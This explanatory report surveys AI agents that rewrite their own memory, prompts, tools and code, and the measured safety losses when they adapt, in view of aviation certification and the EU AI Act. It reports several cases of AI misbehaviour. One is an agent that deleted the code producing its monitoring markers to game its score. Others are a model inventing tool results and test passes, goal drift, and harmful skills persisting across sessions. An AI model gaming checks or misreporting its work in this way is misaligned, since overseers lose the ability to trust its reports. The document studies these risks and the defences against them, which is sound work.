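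OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary may leave out details that affect its answers, and the list of sources under an answer may also be incomplete. To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete it everywhere it occurs, including the saved memory, the original chat and any file or connected app. The option to stop ChatGPT from mentioning something again leaves the original source in place. OpenAI keeps the newer form of memory off in its healthcare and regulated business workspaces unless an administrator makes it available.

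Gemini can also use past chats. Google turned this on by default when it extended the feature to Canada, but users can switch it off. They can also find, edit and delete the facts they have asked Gemini to save, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes.

These controls mainly serve the person whose information it is. An inspector would need a record of what the memory contained when the assistant gave a particular piece of advice. On its Enterprise plans, Anthropic logs when an owner turns memory on or off for the whole organisation, but not when a member edits a memory. Exports include the current memories, so an inspector who arrived in September could read what an assistant remembers then, but might have no way to reconstruct what it remembered in July. Ding and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the 435 works they surveyed, where researchers paid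 more attention to building up and retrieving stored information than to governing it or recovering from errors in it.

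## Agents that rewrite their own instructions, tools and code

Besides writing notes to persistent memory, some agents can rewrite their standing instructions, their tools and the program that runs them, usually with the model's weights still frozen. These changes can affect every answer, whereas a note affects an answer only when a search retrieves it.

In a laboratory search, software tries many versions of an agent on test problems, and developers can freeze the best one and test it again before release. This is still development, even though a machine does the designing, and a regulator could assess the result like any other design. The rewriting continues after certification only if the released agent is still allowed to rewrite itself.

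### Prompts and playbooks

The standing instructions, or prompt, are the easiest part to rewrite. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automates the trial and error engineers usually go through to write a prompt. Developers supply a starting prompt, some example tasks and a way to score answers. The software splits the tasks into two sets, then runs a loop that uses one set for practice and the other for comparing prompts.

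1. Choose a prompt to improve. The software picks from the prompts that lead on at least one comparison task, so a prompt that handles one unusual fault well can survive a mediocre average.

2. Run it. The agent attempts three practice tasks. The software records its reasoning and tool calls, and collects feedback in words as well as a score, such as an error message or a list of documents that the agent missed.

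3. Propose a change. A language model reads the prompt, the record and the feedback, and writes a new version.

4. Score the change. The agent repeats the same three tasks with the new prompt.

5. Keep or discard it. If the score has not risen, the software discards the new prompt. Otherwise it adds the prompt to the pool and scores it on all the comparison tasks.

When the software has used all its allotted trial runs, it returns the prompt with the highest average score on the comparison tasks. Developers then test that prompt on a third set of tasks that the search did not use.

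With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score across six benchmarks from 53.0% to 65.2%, and all the GEPA runs together cost $86. With the smaller Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average from 45.2% to 54.9%. Reinforcement learning on Qwen's weights reached only 48.9% and used 24,000 trial runs per benchmark, compared with an average of about 3,900 for GEPA, but it did better than GEPA on competition mathematics.

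Agrawal and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, looking for additions to a prompt that would make the model perform worse without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition problems from 76% to 10%. It kept the same task and answer format but added trivia, including that honey never spoils. The model then ended most of its responses with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer. The search was designed to do harm, so this doesn't show how often a rewrite goes wrong by accident. But an engineer comparing the two prompts would probably have approved the change, so edits need to be tested as well as read.

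An agent can use the same kind of loop in service. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) have an agent build a playbook, a long list of strategies and warnings that the model reads with each task. One model call attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into short entries. Ordinary code then merges the entries into the playbook. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled the agent.

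The researchers ran the method both before release and during use. They tested it with the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. The agent scored 42.4% without a playbook and 59.4% with one built from training tasks and then frozen. Building that playbook took 357 trial runs and about two and a half hours. When the agent started with a playbook from training and kept updating it after every test task, it scored 59.5%. The two playbook scores aren't strictly comparable, because only the frozen playbook was built using correct answers. Without them, a frozen playbook scored 57.2%. Even so, an applicant could have gained most of the improvement before certification if the work in service resembled the training tasks.

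Updating in service also carried more risk when feedback was poor. When an agent updated its playbook without seeing correct answers, its score on labelling terms in financial documents fell from 70.7% to 67.3%, though its score on financial calculations still rose from 67.5% to 78.5%.

The most abrupt failure came from an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model rewrites the whole text at each update. After 60 updates, the text was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 63.7% without adaptation. At the next update, the model condensed the text to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%. An inspector who checked the agent after update 60 would have found it more accurate than the approved version. The playbook method is meant to prevent this kind of collapse by adding and editing separate entries.

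### Skills and tools

Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues presented in 2023, was an early agent that extended its own abilities during use. It played the video game Minecraft, wrote small programs for tasks such as crafting tools, and saved the working ones in a library for later use. It didn't change its own improvement process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) identifies this as a limit of such systems, because the agent can explore only what that fixed process allows.

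A skill library can make an agent more predictable. Zhou and colleagues explain that a model without one often works out a long procedure from scratch each time, with varying results, while an agent with stored skills can combine ones that have already been validated. This benefit depends on someone having validated the skills, even when the agent writes nearly all of them itself, as in *Memento-Skills*.

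Newer systems also revise the procedure for learning. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that evolves both its context and its skills for building that context. It reached higher training accuracy than the playbook method with 4.8 times fewer trial runs, and its contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task. An applicant with such a system can no longer treat the rule for what the agent writes down as fixed.

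*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example of rewriting during use. It starts with a coding agent that can only type commands. After each step, the agent receives a short prompt to consider whether a new tool would help. If so, it writes a script, runs it and may revise it later. One problem involved library catalogue records in a binary format, so the agent wrote a program to display them. Xia and colleagues argue that preparing such tools in advance would not work as well, because the need for them becomes clear only partway through a problem.

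They tested the agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, writing tools raised the success rate from 70.6% to 75.4% and the average cost per problem from $0.56 to $0.68. With Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate rose from 74.2% to 77.4% at almost the same cost. These gains are modest, but they require no search beforehand. That also means an assessor has no finished tool to test before the agent uses it.

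### The agent's own program

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace the proof with a test. (They are a different team from the one that developed the playbooks.)

The search starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its working descendants. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive with a probability proportional to

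w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the agent's benchmark score as a fraction and n is the number of its working children. An agent that scores 0.5 and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that scores only 0.3 but has no children gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to build on the weaker one.

A separate model then reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one improvement. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code. The copy attempts 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it passes, and the most promising copies attempt another 140. The search keeps any copy that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, and discards the rest.

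After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it attempted, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. A cheaper run with o3-mini raised the score on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. These models are old and current ones score far higher, but how the search progressed is still informative. Many of the changes were mundane, such as an editing tool that could replace one piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file.

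Only 51% of the agents that the search produced on SWE-bench could still edit code properly, and two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. A laboratory can tolerate such failures because it can go back to any agent in the archive. The researchers also tried the search without an archive, so that the latest working agent always modified itself. This is much closer to what an agent in service would do, and it reached only 23.0%.

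Improvements to a scaffold may also depend on the model inside it. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scaffold from the SWE-bench run scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the original. But the scaffold from the Polyglot run added only about one point on that benchmark when the researchers replaced o3-mini with either of two Claude models. An airline that changed its language model could therefore lose the benefit of a rewritten scaffold.

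### An agent that gamed its score

Jenny Zhang and colleagues also used the search on a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result without running the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none of them.

To detect this, the scaffold added special markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the scoring software counted the text as an imitation and lowered the score. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 through genuine improvements. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications because it had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The fault remained, but the scoring software could no longer detect it. The researchers call this objective hacking. It happened even though they had hidden the scoring code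 from the agents, and they found it more common when the code was visible.

The researchers ran every agent in an isolated environment and deployed none of them. The same weakness would matter in deployment if an approved agent could edit the code that produces its own monitoring records.

### Rewriting the improvement process, and the weights

Later systems changed how the search works. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine considers the performance of an agent's whole lineage when choosing what to develop. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can rewrite the procedure it uses to propose improvements. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote that procedure and the system could not change it. The new system's gains on Polyglot were similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, and it also improved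 at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots.

This system added several features to itself, including persistent memory and performance tracking. An agent that a regulator approved without a memory could therefore acquire one if it were still allowed to edit its code. The researchers used frozen models and fixed benchmarks, and they say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), a security study that ran the published software, describes the system's self-improvement as rewriting instructions, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine writes new tools. Even specialists evidently find it hard to distinguish changing a prompt from changing a program.

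All of these systems leave the language model's weights unchanged, but the system in *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) can also train them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the full record of each attempt by an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b, then either rewrites the agent's scaffold or chooses a reinforcement learning method and trains the model's weights.

On LawBench, a test of matching Chinese criminal cases to 191 possible charges, the agent scored 13.5% with its first scaffold, 50.0% after the scaffold rewrites and 70.1% after weight training as well. The paper doesn't report the cost. The 70.1% probably overstates the gain, because attempts during training were scored on the same test cases as the final result. In a second task, speeding up a program for a graphics processor, most of the gain came from weight training. Rewriting the scaffold made the program 1.14 times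 as fast, and training the weights brought that to 14 times.

In the law experiment, the scaffold also stopped being conventional software. The rewrites turned it into a pipeline built around a standard text classifier, a small machine-learning model that has to be trained on examples. The language model's weights were still frozen, but the agent now contained a second model with its own weights.

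### A design change, whether or not it is learning

EASA leaves the software around a model to existing guidance, so a scaffold that contains no model is ordinary software. An agent that rewrites the scaffold in service makes an unapproved design change, and an inspector can object to that change without deciding whether the agent has learned anything. On board an aircraft, the new code would need the same evidence under DO-178C whether a person or a program wrote it. Programs that alter their own instructions have a long history, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so software engineers have met this problem before.

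This argument is simpler than the one about a growing notebook, and it seems decisive for permanent changes to program code. If the new scaffold contains a trained classifier, as in the law experiment, the applicant would also have to take the classifier through learning assurance. If the agent trained the classifier on operational data, the applicant could not defend the system by pointing out that the language model is frozen.

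Temporary tools are harder to classify. Xia and colleagues write both that their agent evolves its own scaffold and that the method leaves the underlying scaffold unchanged. An applicant could reasonably call a short script an output, like any other command the agent types, but an inspector could reply that a stored program the agent calls repeatedly is part of the system. A sensible dividing line is whether the script is kept after the task. Engineers can treat the whole session as something to test if the operator deletes the script afterwards, but if the agent keeps it for the next aircraft, the operator is running new software.

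### Whether a prompt is code, data or configuration

Some developers already treat prompts as code. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps them in the same repository as the program, and Hebbar and colleagues define the scaffold, including its prompt, as fixed code. If prompts are code, every rewrite is a new software version, and someone would have to trace it to requirements and verify it before the agent could use it. But the usual verification methods are poorly suited to prompts. Testers can show that they have run every line of a program, but a sentence of English has no comparable measure of coverage, and its effect depends on the model and the rest of the context.

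The prompt also resembles a parameter data item. Engineers could handle it like an engine's calibration table, fixing a format and limits in advance and verifying each new version before use. But even in a playbook with numbered entries, the part of each entry that guides the model is free text. The prompt with the trivia could have passed a check on length and format. Most of the assurance would have to come from testing each new version, and an agent that rewrites its prompt overnight and uses it the next morning would skip those tests.

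Treating the prompt as configuration works best when there are only a few options. An applicant could submit five prompts, test the agent with each, and let the airline or the agent switch between them, much as the flight computer looks up its settings in a table engineers have already analysed. This approach permits only selection, because the earlier tests don't cover a sixth prompt written by the agent.

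In the mathematics of *GEPA*, Agrawal and colleagues count both a system's prompts and its weights as "learnable parameters", although their method changes only the prompts. If EASA's definition used "parameters" in this sense, an agent that continuously updated its prompt from operational data would be learning online. EASA almost certainly meant the numbers inside the model, so an inspector could not rely on this reading. Gao and colleagues' definition of learning would cover such an agent more easily, because it includes lasting changes to reasoning procedures.

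These classifications depend on where a developer stores the text. Suppose the troubleshooting assistant concludes from its repairs that it should suggest the valve first. Adding this conclusion to its standing instructions changes a controlled part of the design, but if it writes the same words in its notebook, the applicant can describe them as an input. The model may read identical text in both cases, so a developer could avoid the stricter treatment by moving a line from one file to another.

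## Measured changes in safety behaviour after adaptation

Rewriting an agent's prompt or adding to its notebook matters most if it alters behaviour that a safety assessment has checked, whatever a regulator calls the change. To check for this, researchers give an agent the same safety test before and after it adapts. Most of the tests consist of harmful requests, such as requests to write malicious software. The refusal rate is the share of requests the agent declines, and the attack success rate is the share it carries out. The two need not add up to 100%, because an agent can also try and fail.

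In most of the experiments, agents became less safe as they adapted. The size of the change depended heavily on the model, and several recent models showed no change in some of the tests.

### Weights, memory, tools and workflow

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) separately tested changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which the agent calls its model and combines the answers).

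One study of weight updates tested open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that had trained themselves on tasks they generated. Every model scored lower on safety tests after this training, and scores fell gradually during 200-step training runs. A computer-use agent retrained on its own failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites that it had previously avoided. Several of the models were originally base models, which have had little training in refusing requests, so the results are weak evidence of how a finished commercial product would change.

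The memory results are more relevant to a frozen model. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through the software problems in SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. With these strategies in its context, its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The result covers only one model, and the comparison can't show whether the strategies' content or the longer prompt caused the drop in refusals.

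Another memory experiment is more relevant to the troubleshooting assistant because it tested for bad advice instead of compliance with malicious requests. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, including the feedback that earlier actions had received. They then gave seven models a new case to handle. No model acted unsafely without the histories, but with them the models did so 71.8% of the time on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst and GPT-5 did best. In one medical case, Gemini reassured a person with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. The researchers designed the histories to prompt unsafe behaviour, so the 71.8% average is not an estimate of how often it would happen in service.

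In another experiment, an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, handled 100 rounds of simulated customer service and answered the same ten test queries every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. An inspection at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, but by round 60 the agent had become much less safe, apparently because it had learned that refunds earn good ratings.

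The study has no measurement for tools from before adaptation. Eight models each created a tool for a harmless task and then reused it where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of these second tasks were unsafe. This shows that self-written tools are often faulty, but not that the agents had become less careful.

The workflow experiment does include safety measurements from before and after adaptation. Software optimised an agent's workflow for coding scores over 20 rounds, using Qwen2.5-72B. The refusal rate for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The harmless-looking new workflow generated three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most harmful one. Because the agent's refusal rate was low to begin with, the experiment is weaker evidence about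 models that start with strong safeguards.

### Harmless experience with frozen weights

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on seven models whose weights were kept fixed. The agents saved notes only from harmless tasks, such as navigating websites or doing simulated household chores, and retrieved the three most relevant notes at each step. The table shows attack success rates in per cent before and after the agents received a fixed set of such notes. BrowserART and Agent-SafetyBench test agents on harmful requests on the web, and SafeAgentBench tests them on dangerous household instructions.

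| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
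| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

All 21 comparisons go in the same direction. Some differences on Agent-SafetyBench are under two points and could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is hard to explain by chance.

This study also controlled for prompt length, which the coding experiment did not. For five of the models, Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with an equal length of extra standing instructions. On BrowserART, the longer instructions raised the attack success rate by 0 to 3 points, while notes that the agent kept adding to during use raised it by 5 to 16. So the content of the notes caused most of the change.

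To find out why, the researchers read the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these notes described how to do a task, and they made the agent more inclined to act when it should have declined. A maintenance notebook could easily have the same bias, because it records which part fixed which fault, while a decision to stop work and call the manufacturer may leave no successful repair to write down.

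In other cases the notes mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, so it completed a harmful task it had previously failed. This explained 18% to 39% of the changed cases on the household test, depending on the model. Part of the measured loss of safety is therefore a gain in competence. An assessor would still want to know about it, because an agent that passed the January test only because of formatting errors had no real safeguard.

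When the agents kept adding notes during use, the attack success rate rose early and then stayed high. None of the models returned to its starting level, and safety declined further in longer runs of about 800 steps. With GPT-4o, retrieving more notes at a time also made the agent less safe, although each note was harmless. The study's main weakness is that it appeared in April 2026 but tested models from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o also did the scoring, although it was one of the models tested.

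### A paired comparison with newer models

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared each adapting agent with a twin that could not adapt. The agents used Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, all with frozen weights. They worked as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to emails, calendars, and financial and medical records. In each sequence of tasks, an adapting agent could change only its standing instructions, only its memory procedures, or only its tools and skills. It worked through five ordinary tasks with feedback. The researchers then switched adaptation off and gave both twins five safety tests.

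An agent failed the tests if it disclosed more than the task required, applied a rule in the wrong setting, stated something without evidence or skipped a required confirmation. A maintenance assistant could make any of these mistakes. The tests didn't involve openly harmful requests.

The adapting agents failed 316 of 720 tests and their non-adapting twins failed none, but this contrast greatly exaggerates the effect. Das and colleagues first kept only tests that the non-adapting agent had passed. They then used software to revise each test up to five times to find a version that the adapting agent would fail and its twin would pass. If two identical agents each failed a quarter of their tests by chance, this kind of search would also find many failures for one and none for the other. The researchers acknowledge that the runs they found are not necessarily representative.

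A fairer comparison counts every version of every test that the search tried. The adapting agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and their twins failed 833 (24%). In 514 cases only the adapting agent failed, and in 242 only the twin did. This is strong evidence of a difference, but the size of the difference is probably still overestimated because the search targeted failures by the adapting agent. The 242 cases also show that adaptation sometimes coincided with safer behaviour.

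In the selected tests, agents that could change their tools and skills failed 56% of the time, compared with 39% for those that could change their standing instructions and 37% for those that could change their memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only when the agent requested it, though it should have removed them by default. Kimi K2.5 failed most often (61%) and GPT 5.6 Luna least (30%). Kimi K2.5 also judged the results and revised the tests, which could have affected the comparison between models.

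Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied whether harm can carry over between sessions through saved skills alone. They ran four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on the same frozen model, MiniMax-M2.7, with several methods for writing skills. After each task they erased everything except the skill library. Each agent completed 18 learning tasks, half of them malicious, and then three harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations of agent and method saved unsafe skills, and in 15 of them the harm carried over into the new session. An unsafe step can survive inside an otherwise useful procedure and run again when a later user asks for a routine job. Few workplaces would give an agent malicious work half of the time, so the study shows that harm can carry over this way but does not estimate how often it would in practice.

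People can also tamper with an agent's memory on purpose. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, covers this risk.

### Long contexts without stored memory

An agent that keeps nothing between sessions can still change during a long one. The simplest possible cause is the length of the prompt. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models the same harmful and harmless tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, but the paper gives the final level as about 10% in one place and half the starting level in another. GPT-5 kept refusing at a steady, high rate. Grok also stopped completing harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, so its safety behaviour changed as part of a general breakdown. Zhao and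 colleagues found little effect from length alone, but they added only as much text as the retrieved notes would have taken up.

The work that accumulates in a session may affect refusals more than padding does. According to *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), models that read both images and text refuse harmful requests less often as the number of tool calls grows. The original request makes up a smaller share of the context as tool results accumulate.

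#### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's departure from the goal in its standing instructions. In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues measured it with a simulated investment fund, in which other people press the agent to give up its assigned goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models, with ten runs per experiment. The assigned goal was profit, and messages urged the agent to favour the environment. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed essentially no drift over 30 steps.

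The newer models behaved differently when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, with its history in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift from the assigned goal. The reasoning versions did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. A model that passes its own test can therefore behave differently after reading another model's record, such as a notebook kept from the assistant's previous model.

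A model's own history can also outweigh its instructions. When the researchers reversed the goal in the standing instructions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did.

In a second simulation, set in an emergency room, most models returned to their assigned goal after inheriting a history of drifting from it. However, that goal was to see insured patients first, and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. Drifting would arguably have been better conduct, so the score measures obedience more than safety. Each simulation also had only two clear goals, while a real job usually involves less obvious trade-offs.

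*Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' drift from a user's instructions levelled off over long conversations, and that reminding the model of its goal lowered the level at which the drift settled. An assessor would still need to know whether that level is acceptable.

#### Changes in stated beliefs

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about politics, moral dilemmas and safety, gave them something to read or discuss, and asked again. "Belief" here means only the answer a model gives. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

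| Activity in between | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with another model | 54.7 | 24.9 | Not tested |
| Persuasion by another model | 72.7 | 27.2 | Not tested |
| Reading long political texts | 13.5 | 18.4 | 27.2 |
| Researching a political topic | 1.7 | 10.6 | 10.8 |

A changed answer isn't always less safe. On the safety questions, the researchers paired a model that would answer a request with one that would refuse it, and Claude often persuaded its partner that the request was harmful. Some of GPT-5's large shift could therefore be towards caution. After research, GPT-5's stated answers barely changed (1.7% of cases), but its choices of action changed in 9.9% of cases. An assessment that only asked the model questions would have missed most of the change in its actions.

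Blanking out the sentences most relevant to a question did not consistently reduce the shift in Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Filtering notes by topic may therefore not remove their influence. Geng and colleagues measured the changes immediately, so nobody knows how long they would last.

#### Misalignment from narrow examples

Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Examples in the context can have the same effect without any training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight answers containing reckless advice about finance or extreme sports and asked it 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. The share of misaligned replies stayed below 1% when the eight answers appeared as documents to consult, and was 30 to 32 percentage points higher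 when the same text appeared as examples of how to respond.

The effect depended strongly on the model. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap of 10.9 points for the finance advice, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap. In Gemini, the finance effect was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened as the context grew. This suggests that harm doesn't simply build up with more text.

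How the notes are presented could matter as much as their content. When Liu and colleagues asked Gemini to continue in the style of the harmful documents, the share of misaligned responses rose from 0% to 68%. The same kind of instruction had no such effect with safe documents. A scaffold that presents old notes as the assistant's own past answers might therefore carry more risk than one that presents them as records. But the researchers chose the harmful examples deliberately, and the test doesn't show that an agent would accumulate such examples in ordinary use.

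### How much of the loss developers can recover

Several of the studies also tested ways to restore the lost safety. The table gives the results, as percentages, for three prompt changes and one system of checks.

| Mitigation | Measure | Before adaptation | After | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a coding agent that its notes are for reference only (Shao and colleagues) | Refusals of harmful code | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
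| The same instruction with the tempting histories (Shao and colleagues) | Unsafe actions | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |
| A safety instruction in the optimised workflow (Shao and colleagues) | Refusals of harmful code | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Checking skills when an agent saves and retrieves them (Mao and colleagues) | Harm in the new session | 0 in a reference run | 21.3 | 4.0 |

Each of the prompt changes recovered only about a quarter of the loss. Changed weights were harder to repair, and extra safety training raised one model's safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Checking the skills worked much better. In Mao and colleagues' system, one model checks each new skill for unsafe passages, and another can delete or narrow them but cannot add text. The system then favours skills with a good record and low estimated risk in later tasks, and retires those that lead to harm. The basic version also removed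 some useful steps. A variant that tests each repair on harmless tasks cut harm by 16.0 points and kept performance within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent.

Another approach is to save notes about refusals as well as successes. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, such notes prevented most of the rise in attack success, even when the agent also had notes from harmful tasks it had carried out. But the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. If the troubleshooting assistant became too cautious, it might tell mechanics to ask someone else so often that they stopped consulting it.

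Some protections act during a session. Liu and colleagues told Gemini to treat the harmful examples as untrusted evidence, using a system message, which carries more authority than a user's text. In four tests, this cut misaligned replies from 40–56% to none of 105. They did not test attacks designed to defeat the message. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, repeating the original request also reduced failures to refuse in every model and benchmark tested.

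Das and colleagues monitored the written reasoning that Kimi K2.5 produced before answering. Their monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from changed tools and skills, because an agent can reason sensibly and then call a faulty tool. The method needs readable reasoning, so the researchers couldn't apply it to Grok 4.3, whose full reasoning is encrypted.

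### Older models, current models and unmeasured conditions

The largest before-and-after losses come from models released in 2025 or earlier, such as Qwen3-Coder and Qwen2.5-72B. The best evidence that harmless notes alone can weaken safety also comes from those models, because the newer studies have no equivalent of Zhao and colleagues' length control. The main evidence on stored changes in more recent models is SEABench's difference of eight percentage points and the skill experiments with MiniMax-M2.7. Neither study tested a GPT-6 model. The recent null results, for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, concern harmful examples in a single context. They are a reason not to assume that every current model is vulnerable, but they do not show that a notebook built up over months would be harmless.

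In the studies of stored changes, agents worked in simulations or on benchmarks. Other language models did most of the scoring, and people checked samples in some cases. Adaptation lasted from a handful of tasks to about 800 steps. An airline that used its assistant for 20 repairs a day would reach 800 repairs in 40 days. Das and colleagues let each agent change only one part of itself, so their results don't cover an agent that revises its instructions, notes and tools together.

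Chen and colleagues also found little evidence on whether developers can remove everything that later came from an unsafe note, or whether a repaired problem returns once the agent starts adapting again. For example, deleting the wrong diagnosis from the assistant's notebook would leave in place any general rule the assistant had already derived from that diagnosis.

None of these experiments followed an agent through months of real use in a safety-related job. Such a study would need a frozen copy of the agent answering the same questions, a record of the agent's notes at each answer, and outcomes checked independently of the agent's advice. It would also have to count rare, serious errors. An airline doing 20 repairs a day would expect to wait about 500 days to see an error that occurs once in 10,000 repairs.

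## When a changed system needs a new assessment

Once an agent's behaviour has changed, a regulator has to decide whether it is still the system that passed its assessment. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system has to show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements before it enters the market or goes into service. If the system later undergoes a "substantial modification", the Act treats it as a new system and the provider has to assess it again.

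The troubleshooting assistant might not be high-risk under the Act, but it can still show how the test would work on an agent that is. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it has a purpose on a separate list, such as screening job applicants. An assistant that advises mechanics from a computer in the maintenance department doesn't clearly fit either description.

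### The test in Article 3(23)

Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

- It happens after the system has entered the market or gone into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or it modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

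The requirements are in Articles 8 to 15 and include accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight. Because all three conditions must hold, an unplanned but harmless change isn't a substantial modification. On a literal reading, a planned change isn't one either, however large. If a planned change broke a requirement, the provider would still have to correct the system, but under a different part of the Act.

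The definition of a substantial modification doesn't depend on where the change is stored, so an agent can undergo one even if its weights are frozen. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, suggests sorting changes into four layers: the model, the system around it, the safeguards, and the arrangements for human oversight. Changes to the system around the model include new tools, new data sources, scaffolds and revised standing instructions.

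The Act's definition, in Article 3(23), covers a change if compliance "is affected", while its preamble, quoted on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, covers any change that "may affect" compliance. An inspector could easily argue that a hundred new notes may affect the assistant's accuracy, but would need test results to show that they have. Recitals help to interpret a law but do not override its articles, so the article's stricter wording probably prevails. When CERRE published its report in June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes count.

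### Learning that the provider planned for

Article 43(4) of the Act has a rule for systems that continue to learn after release. In the version on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to such a system "and its performance" are not a substantial modification if the provider pre-determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, changed Article 43 in July 2026. The Commission's page still shows the earlier wording, so a provider should check the amended text before relying on this rule.

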